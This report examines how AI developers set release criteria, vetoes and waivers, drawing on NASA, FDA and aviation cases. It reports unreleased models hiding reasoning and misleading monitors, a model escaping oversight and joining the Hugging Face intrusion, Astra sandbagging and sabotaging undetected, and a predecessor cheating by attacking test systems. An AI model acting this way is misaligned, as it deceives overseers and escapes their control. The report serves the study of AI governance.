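Anthropic held a 24-hour review before staff could use Mythos Preview widely. The review was the company's first of this kind, so it had recognised internal deployment as a decision in its own right. But a day is too short to find rare failures. Late in testing, when staff had already been using the model for weeks, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and trust its monitoring too much.

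Some effects of internal use would be hard to undo. If Anthropic withdrew Model 2, the code it had written would remain, and so would any later model that had learned from its data. Engineers could in principle trace and replace these, but only if they had kept careful records of their origins. An unreleased model can also harm outsiders directly, as happened in July 2026, when one of OpenAI's took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

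The choice between releasing a model and keeping it for internal use became a public controversy on 24 November. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

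An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. One requires it to isolate its frontier-model training environments from the internet, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

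Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company disputed in its printed reply that the debates took place. But the sources are anonymous, worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and the report contains no test results. The report is good evidence that informed employees hold these fears, but much weaker evidence of how common the fears are or how dangerous the models are. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier, but it was not one of the models under debate.

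Anthropic's reply is right, and it is a problem for the proposal to keep the strongest models in-house. If a model deceives the people who monitor it, the employees who would use it every day are relying on the same unreliable monitoring that makes a public release unsafe. Keeping the model in-house would limit the number of users but leave it close to the company's most sensitive systems and to the training of its successors. If the fears are justified, the developer would have to stop running the model, or run it only in a sandbox, until the company had a way to control it.

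Some people Mills spoke to favour a compromise in which the companies keep the model and sell narrower products based on it, for science, mathematics or business. This could work well in mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified it. Anyone can safely use a proof that has passed such a check, even if they distrust the model that produced it. A business that wants an agent to run its accounts can't check the work that way, because many of the agent's actions will take effect before anyone has looked at them.

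## Criteria fixed in advance

In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debated their strongest models after their companies had already paid to build them. The discussion would have been easier before training began, when nobody knew which model a strict rule would hold back. A developer makes an *advance commitment* when it writes down, before the pressure begins, which results would require it to hold a model back. People under pressure then only have to check whether a condition is met, rather than decide again how much risk they can accept.

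### How a launch criterion works

American launch rules for lightning grew out of two accidents. Lightning hit the Apollo 12 moon rocket twice just after take-off in 1969, and in 1987 NASA lost an uncrewed Atlas-Centaur rocket after it triggered a lightning strike. The rules set measurable limits. For example, a team generally has to wait 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path. The launch weather officer is responsible for checking the limits. The default is no-go unless the officer has clear and convincing evidence that the weather breaks none of the rules.

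On 27 May 2020 SpaceX was about to launch the first astronauts from American soil in nine years, and the president had come to watch. The team stopped the countdown less than 17 minutes before lift-off because of electrical charge in the atmosphere. The weather criteria had been fixed in advance, so nobody had to weigh the president's disappointment against the risk of lightning that afternoon. The team launched three days later.

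Launch criteria need a procedure for exceptions because no rule fits every case. A *waiver* is recorded permission to proceed when a criterion is not met. The record should make people think before they sign and let others see how often criteria are waived, but this works only if somebody reads it. In the summer of 1985, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of damage to the booster seals. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, then waived it for six flights in a row, so it stopped none of them. The Presidential Commission that investigated Challenger found that the senior officials who approved its launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

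### A vaccine rule that held

In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told companies what it would need before authorising a Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use. One requirement was that researchers had followed at least half of the people in the main trial for two months or more after their last dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

The follow-up requirement made an authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance containing it for about two weeks, then let it through after the agency published the requirement in a briefing document for its outside advisers. President Trump called the requirement a political hit job. Pfizer announced its first good result on 9 November, applied on 20 November, when it had the required follow-up, and received its authorisation on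 11 December.

Two months of follow-up could not rule out rare harm. Pfizer's trial had about 38,000 participants with the required median follow-up of two months, and half of them had received the vaccine, so roughly 9,500 vaccinated people had passed the two-month mark. If none of them had suffered a particular side effect by then, the rule of three suggests it would probably affect fewer than 1 person in about 3,200. Doctors recognised one such problem, an inflammation of the heart mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received the vaccine. The rule also caused delay during a deadly wave of the disease, since 11 days passed between the first good result and the application.

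### A landing rule that mostly doesn't

Airlines have a landing rule that looks just as clear. An approach is *unstable* if the aircraft is too fast, descending too steeply or not set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. The pilot must then *go around*, or climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent organisation that studies accidents, found that pilots go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

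Both rules have a measurable limit and a default of no-go, so those features can't explain the difference in compliance. Pfizer couldn't authorise its own vaccine, whereas a pilot both wants to land and decides whether the approach is good enough. The FDA also had weeks to apply its rule, while a pilot has seconds. A breach of the vaccine rule would have been public because anyone could check the trial's median follow-up, but a landing after an unstable approach usually passes without comment.

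The most important difference is probably feedback. Nearly every unstable approach ends in a safe landing, and pilots who see this every few weeks come to think the rule is too strict. In the foundation's research, many pilots did regard the criteria as unrealistic, and many managers tolerated breaches. Vaughan described the same process at NASA as the normalisation of deviance. The FDA applied its new rule to only a handful of vaccines, so nobody had time to get used to breaking it.

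AI developers resemble the pilots in most of these respects. They judge their own models, outsiders see little of the process, and release decisions come often. OpenAI, for example, released major models in July, September and November 2026. A developer that loosens a criterion once will usually do so without consequences, and will soon be tempted to do it again for another release.

### What three developers have committed to

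The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the closest thing the AI industry has to launch criteria. They differ in what triggers their rules, what the developer must then do, and how it can make exceptions.

| Framework | Trigger | Required safeguard | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, before deployment at High and also during development at Critical | Leaders can reject their advisers' recommendations; OpenAI may adjust requirements after a rival's release |
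| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in sensitive roles; automated research | Anthropic's own safety plans; stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, with additional Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | A safety case that an internal body approves before broad deployment | Google DeepMind judges which risks are acceptable |

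OpenAI's clause about rivals works like a waiver, with better conditions than most. The company must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under the clause, and in 2025 it promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because if every developer stays slightly above the least careful one, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their promises. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

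Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. This report takes the requirement for an approved safety case from ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms and a weaker source than the framework itself. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that the company explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds the 2026 version improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

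These policies tend to define the capabilities that trigger safeguards more precisely than the safeguards themselves. OpenAI describes fairly exactly what a model with Critical cyber ability can do, but its standard for safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" risk, has no number attached. Anthropic asks for "a strong argument", which is similarly imprecise. A rocket launch team with rules like these would know exactly when to consider lightning, but would have to decide on launch day how much risk to accept.

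### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a much weaker one.

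Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

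The first two reasons explain why Anthropic could not persuade others, which was one of the policy's aims, but not why it should release itself from its own promise, because it had handled the ambiguity well enough by treating models as dangerous when it was unsure, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

The third reason is stronger, but it also supports the critics' case. If a safeguard is impossible, a promise not to proceed without it is a promise to stop, and critics can fairly say that Anthropic dropped the promise because it might soon have had to act on it. Anthropic answers with a version of the argument about rivals, that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace of development. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid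 slowing development*.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own opinion, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

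Karnofsky is right about the policy's text, but the critics have a point about its value, because a commitment gives little protection if the company that made it can undo it. Anthropic at least changed the policy openly and explained why. It could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it wrote that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

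The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that can replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or have dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will also delay until it matches their protections. Neither promise covers a close race with a competitor that has not contained the risk, when the pressure to go ahead would be greatest.

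If Anthropic goes ahead in that situation mainly because others create similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected the decision. This is still a waiver, but it is better than an unrecorded exception.

An April revision to Anthropic's policy made it clearer that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and in November it delayed its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company would use the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, but mentioned no measurable result that would end the delay in January. That article described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*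 (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

In the same November essay that announced the delay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that building AI safely was possible. This is hardly a criterion, since it depends on the beliefs of the people it is supposed to restrain. His proposed waiting period is much closer to one, because anyone with access to the dates can check whether a developer waited long enough. Nolan reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The wait is useful only if someone studies the model during it.

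### Accepting a risk under the European code

Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to fix part of the decision in advance. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

A developer that signs this chapter must write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each serious risk, it defines tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then adds a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk is acceptable with that margin, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model. If it isn't, the developer must act, for instance by restricting the model, holding it back or withdrawing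 it, and must assess the risk again before going on.

The margin is the useful part of this step. If a developer's tests can't show whether a model is just below a tier or just above it, the developer should treat it as above. A weakness is that each developer sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, although it has to show its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document of May 2026, covers the legal rules. In it, OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The company therefore applies two sets of criteria to its models. This is harmless if staff always follow the stricter set, but when hurried they may be tempted to use the other.

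### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so it is the best available test of whether a threshold binds.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, based on a few days of tests and on expert opinion. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced this conclusion and a pause in work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended its monitoring to every use of its Astra model that involved tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

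By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and during that test the model found and used two flaws that were still unknown. In other assessments it broke into a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. In the same post, OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

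The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did. The company stopped some work and accepted both a delay and monitoring that adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI also treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, the default that NASA abandoned the night before the Challenger launch.

It is much less clear that the threshold could have stopped the release, because OpenAI had not published a standard for how good the safeguards had to be. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent. But an attacker who tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. This overstates the danger, because OpenAI has further filters behind the model's own refusals. Without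 a standard set beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was good enough.

In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI didn't say in the post how many cases there were, so the rule of three can't be used to calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate.

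One of the most worrying results, a decline in monitorability, had no threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a fair reason to worry less. But a company that relies on monitors as a second layer of defence could decide beforehand how far monitorability may fall. In November, OpenAI proposed that the industry's first threshold should concern reliable monitoring.

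OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework while deciding whether Astra, its most capable model, met it. It announced the planned revision on 18 August, between the first finding and the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the company's view that the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The changes OpenAI described were stricter than the old rules, and it judged Astra under the existing framework, so there is no sign that it moved the threshold to let the model through. Still, it would have been better to finish one process before starting the other, or to give the revision to people with no part in the release.

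### The training pauses

Capability thresholds explain only part of OpenAI's training pauses. The two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face as well as the doubts about Astra. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in Constantin's article, the company had left the model that escaped unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. The safeguards in any rule that begins with a capability level will fail to take effect if the developer underestimates the model.

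OpenAI also published no precise condition for resuming. In August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but did not say how much. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The controls it had described that month were meant to prevent any single failure from giving a model internet access.

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a configuration mistake gave a model in training limited internet access, which led to the 11-day halt. The incident is decent evidence that the August controls were too weak, or that OpenAI had not fully applied them. The halt is also evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop again within weeks, at considerable cost.

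IT之家 reports that the company has since built a system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, even if a research project has no shutdown mechanism of its own. This makes a stopping rule much easier to follow, though somebody still has to give the command.

Incidents and bad alignment results seem to have held back more of OpenAI's work in 2026 than capability thresholds did. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September, fell short on honesty and on staying within its permissions. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed related abilities, such as undermining safeguards and acting alone for long periods, only as areas for research. A developer can make a good decision without a rule, as OpenAI seems to have done with Astra, but outsiders can't count on it to decide the same way next time.

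### Premortems, devil's advocates and late announcements

Organisations often add procedures to help people resist pressure before a decision. In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. A 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, and that it mattered little whether they imagined it in the past or the future. Advocates of premortems often cite the paper to claim that the method makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. It doesn't show this, because the researchers counted and classified people's explanations without testing whether they were right.

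In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly by asking students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than a general critique or a list of pros and cons did. This is useful if a team is overconfident, as launch teams may well be, but the study did not show that premortems improved decisions. Klein also invented the method, so independent tests would be useful.

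A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people who heard a devil's advocate did better than people who heard only an expert's recommendation. But in a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more solutions, and more original ones, when someone really disagreed than when someone played the part. A role-player is easier to ignore because everyone knows the objections will stop when the meeting ends.

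Both procedures take little effort, and a developer could sensibly use them to decide what to test. In a premortem a month before OpenAI's sycophantic update, staff might well have suggested that users would reward flattery, since they were already discussing sycophancy. But neither procedure can replace a criterion, because a team can hold an excellent premortem and still launch without resolving any of the problems it listed.

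Another option is to announce a launch only after deciding on it. The support for this is mostly reasoning rather than experiment. An executive who hasn't promised a launch can decide against it without retracting anything. OpenAI almost followed this order with Astra. On 1 September it announced that the safeguards were sufficient and that the model would be available soon, but described a new wave of attacks on those safeguards as still under way. Two days later it listed new rounds of attacks among the completed work. Nothing suggests that they went badly, but a bad result would have forced OpenAI to retract a public statement. The FDA instead announced the date its advisers would meet to discuss Pfizer's vaccine, which told the public when to expect news without promising a particular outcome.

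### Rules written too early

One objection to fixing criteria in advance is that people who write a rule a year before a launch know less than the people who apply it. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. The company found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and it has revised its threshold for automated research several times. Part of that threshold is that the rate of AI progress doubles. If progress normally multiplies a measure of effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

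Whether a rule is still worth having depends on how badly pressure distorts judgement. Suppose an early rule gives the wrong answer in 10 launches out of 100, while decision-makers with the latest information are wrong in 5 out of 100 when calm and 20 out of 100 under pressure. The rule then does better if more than a third of launches take place under pressure. These figures are invented, but a developer that expects to be under pressure at most of its launches should accept a fairly crude rule.

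A rule can also be written later than the objection assumes. The FDA set its requirement ten months into the pandemic, when it knew a good deal about the disease and the trials, but before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It specified how much evidence it needed and left the design of the vaccine to the companies. A developer could similarly set pass marks for a new model's safeguards after watching the previous model in use but before testing the new one.

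Rules will still need to change, and the danger is that developers will change them to suit the next launch. According to Anthropic's history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after the policy's three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, partly because the shorter one encouraged rushed tests. That is a good reason, since a deadline in a safety rule can create schedule pressure just as other deadlines do. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would hardly affect the relevant risks.

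Anthropic may have been right both times, and outsiders know about the changes only because it publishes a log of them. But when a developer loosens a rule days before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has learned something or given in to pressure. A developer could avoid this doubt by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only from the next model onwards. Under that policy, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard, or Anthropic would have had to sign and explain a waiver.

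## Who can say no, and how dissent reaches them

A waiver restrains a developer only if someone other than the person who wants to launch signs it. Mulloy's six waivers for the shuttle's boosters restrained nobody, because he managed the boosters.

A reviewer with a *veto* can stop a launch, while an adviser can only tell the decision-maker that the system isn't ready. Somebody also needs the final authority to settle disagreements, and in most organisations that person can overrule a veto. If they can do so privately, without writing anything down, the veto amounts to advice. The veto is much stronger if they have to sign a record that others will read.

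A reviewer who is independent on the organisation chart may not be independent in practice. That depends partly on who pays her, who decides on her promotion and who gives her information. A safety officer whose bonus depends on the release date has a reason to keep quiet. A professor on an outside panel has no bonus to lose, but if she sees only the launch team's slides, she can approve a bad system without knowing it is bad.

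Even a body with complete legal power may be unable to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days he had his job back. A board that remembers this may hesitate to stop a release, even though the dispute wasn't about a particular one.

### Five reviewers

Suppose five people review a system with a serious defect, and each has a 30 per cent chance of catching it. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If any one of them can veto the launch, they will stop it about 83 per cent of the time. But if they all rely on the same test report or yield to the same impatient executive, they will tend to miss the same things, and the figure will fall towards the 30 per cent for a single reviewer.

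The chance of stopping a flawed launch can fall further if reviewers find the defect and keep quiet. If each reviewer who finds it speaks up only one time in ten, because earlier objections changed nothing, five otherwise independent reviewers stop the launch 14 per cent of the time. A single reviewer who always spoke up would stop it about twice as often.

Each added veto also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound systems, the chance that five reviewers with vetoes will stop a sound system is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The table applies these figures to 100 systems, of which 10 are defective.

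| Rule for stopping a launch | Defective systems stopped (of 10) | Sound systems stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Any one of five objects | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| At least two of five object | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| A majority of five objects | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Majority voting is a poor way to use reviewers who each miss most defects. In both columns, requiring two objections is better than relying on a single reviewer. Giving every reviewer a veto stops 3.6 more defective systems than the two-objection rule, but also about 18 more sound ones. The veto is therefore worth having if releasing a defective system does more than about five times as much harm as stopping a sound one. That seems likely for a powerful AI system, especially if a veto leads to a few more days of tests rather than cancellation.

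### How NASA gave its engineers more power

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, explained, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would independently verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly, so shuttle managers could no longer label a foam loss an "action" and fly on. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

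NASA put the new authority in its chief engineer's office. A task group that reviewed its preparations to resume flights thought this met the intent of the recommendation, according to a report carried by SpaceRef. By 2023 NASA had three *technical authorities*, for engineering, safety, and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that these officials get their power from the head of the agency and their funding from outside the programmes they review. If they disagree with a programme, the dispute moves up one level at a time, to the head of the agency if necessary.

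Other employees can use a procedure called *formal dissent*. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), it is for someone who thinks a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. It is weaker than a veto, but it takes an engineer's objection past the manager who rejected it. The procedure is meant to prevent what happened before Challenger's launch, when the officials who approved it never learned that Thiokol's engineers were opposed.

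### Starliner's return

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024 for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and for a while it could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in Starliner or keep them on the station until a SpaceX capsule could collect them early the next year.

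Ground tests showed that a Teflon seal inside the thrusters swelled when hot and restricted the flow of propellant. The engineers couldn't predict how much use the thrusters could take on the way home before failing again. Boeing was still willing to fly the crew, according to SpaceNews.

NASA made the decision on 24 August at a readiness review, which it had described as the place where people present formal dissents and managers try to reconcile them. SpacePolicyOnline (2024) reported that the agency polled its engineering and safety centre, the flight operations directorate, the managers of the programmes involved, the three technical authorities and the directors of four field centres. They all voted to bring the capsule back empty. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, said he was a little surprised and had expected more disagreement.

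At the time, this looked like a success for the reforms. Three weeks before the vote, Kent Rominger of NASA's outside safety panel said the culture appeared healthy and managers were listening to people with different opinions. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that NASA officials said there were no formal dissents in mid-August because there was no agreed plan yet to dissent from.

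The investigation report that NASA published in February 2026 is much less flattering. It drew on 66 interviews, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes its account of how leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the flights, kept signalling that they were ready to accept the risk and undock. The technical authorities and the station programme felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their views. Senior officials had to step in to get more analysis before the final decision. One person recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

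Rominger's praise is hard to reconcile with the later interviews, which are probably closer to what most people experienced. Several people complained about how the meetings were conducted without being asked, and the investigators spoke to everyone from senior managers to line engineers. Hindsight may have influenced the interviews, since everyone knew by then that NASA had rejected Boeing's view. The investigators also found that the discussions improved late in the mission, after Boeing replaced some key people.

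The empty capsule landed safely, but one thruster on the crew module failed on the way down. Officials said that week that the crew would have been fine, but the 2026 report said that losing that thruster's one remaining backup would have killed them. NASA therefore had good reason to keep the astronauts off, even though nothing worse happened.

The same system had let the astronauts launch, which is harder to explain. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without solving the underlying heat problem. Its reviewers were independently funded but poorly informed, because NASA had taken what the investigators called a "hands-off approach" to the contract and did not know the spacecraft well. The programme's leaders also badly wanted a second working crew vehicle. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the planned launch date was less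 than six months away, so there was rarely a quiet time to raise a problem that would be slow and expensive to fix.

NASA's safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges in its 2025 annual report. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the panel's four conditions for it to work: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders.

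### Who decides at three AI developers

OpenAI's internal reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, do not meet the first of these conditions. The group assesses each covered model and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, company leaders appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can reappoint them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the go/no-go decision. Leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

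The group's role is therefore advisory. It works mainly from reports that OpenAI compiles, though it may ask outside experts for an opinion. The company keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework doesn't require it to tell the public when leaders have overruled the group.

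OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds the veto over releases. Tweakers reported that OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024 and gave it the power to delay releases. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened that power. The committee stayed with the nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

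On paper this is a strong veto, and Kolter has more distance from the business than the company's executives do. But the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, or how often, it has used the veto.

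At Anthropic, under the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made go/no-go decisions together. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, so one founder was checking another. They had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need the trust's permission. The trustees, who hold no shares, choose some of the directors, which gives them long-term influence over the company but little over an imminent launch. Under the trust's 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change its powers without the trustees' consent.

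Under the July 2026 policy, the trust must also approve the waiver that lets Anthropic go ahead mainly because of its competitors. This gives people without shares a veto, but only if the company admits that competitors are its main reason. The board can stop a release in any case, as company boards generally can.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework named an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council as internal bodies that could approve the response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. These councils have more power than advisers because they can withhold approval. But they are part of the company they review, and outsiders can't learn from the framework whether any of them has ever refused.

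### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, once had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India without first getting the committee's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described this to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it.

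Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that OpenAI's directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway and asked about the missed review. The director was leaving a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the tests. According to Hagey, Altman had also told the directors that the joint committee had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of them.

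Hagey describes a third disagreement, over a later model called GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the committee. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he told her he had not said that.

Hagey relied heavily on people who had fallen out with Altman. Honest confusion is also possible, because the committee was new and its rules may have been unclear. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal concluded in 2024 that the old board had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about product safety. Microsoft's confirmation is the firmest evidence, but it covers only the Indian tests. Nobody needed to overrule the committee to run those tests, because a committee can't stop a launch it doesn't know about. A developer could close this gap by setting up the servers to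 refuse to run a model for customers until the reviewers have recorded their approval.

### OpenAI's preparedness team

A reviewer can also lose influence when a company moves the people who supply the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report, which said that senior people in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody seems to have lost their job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

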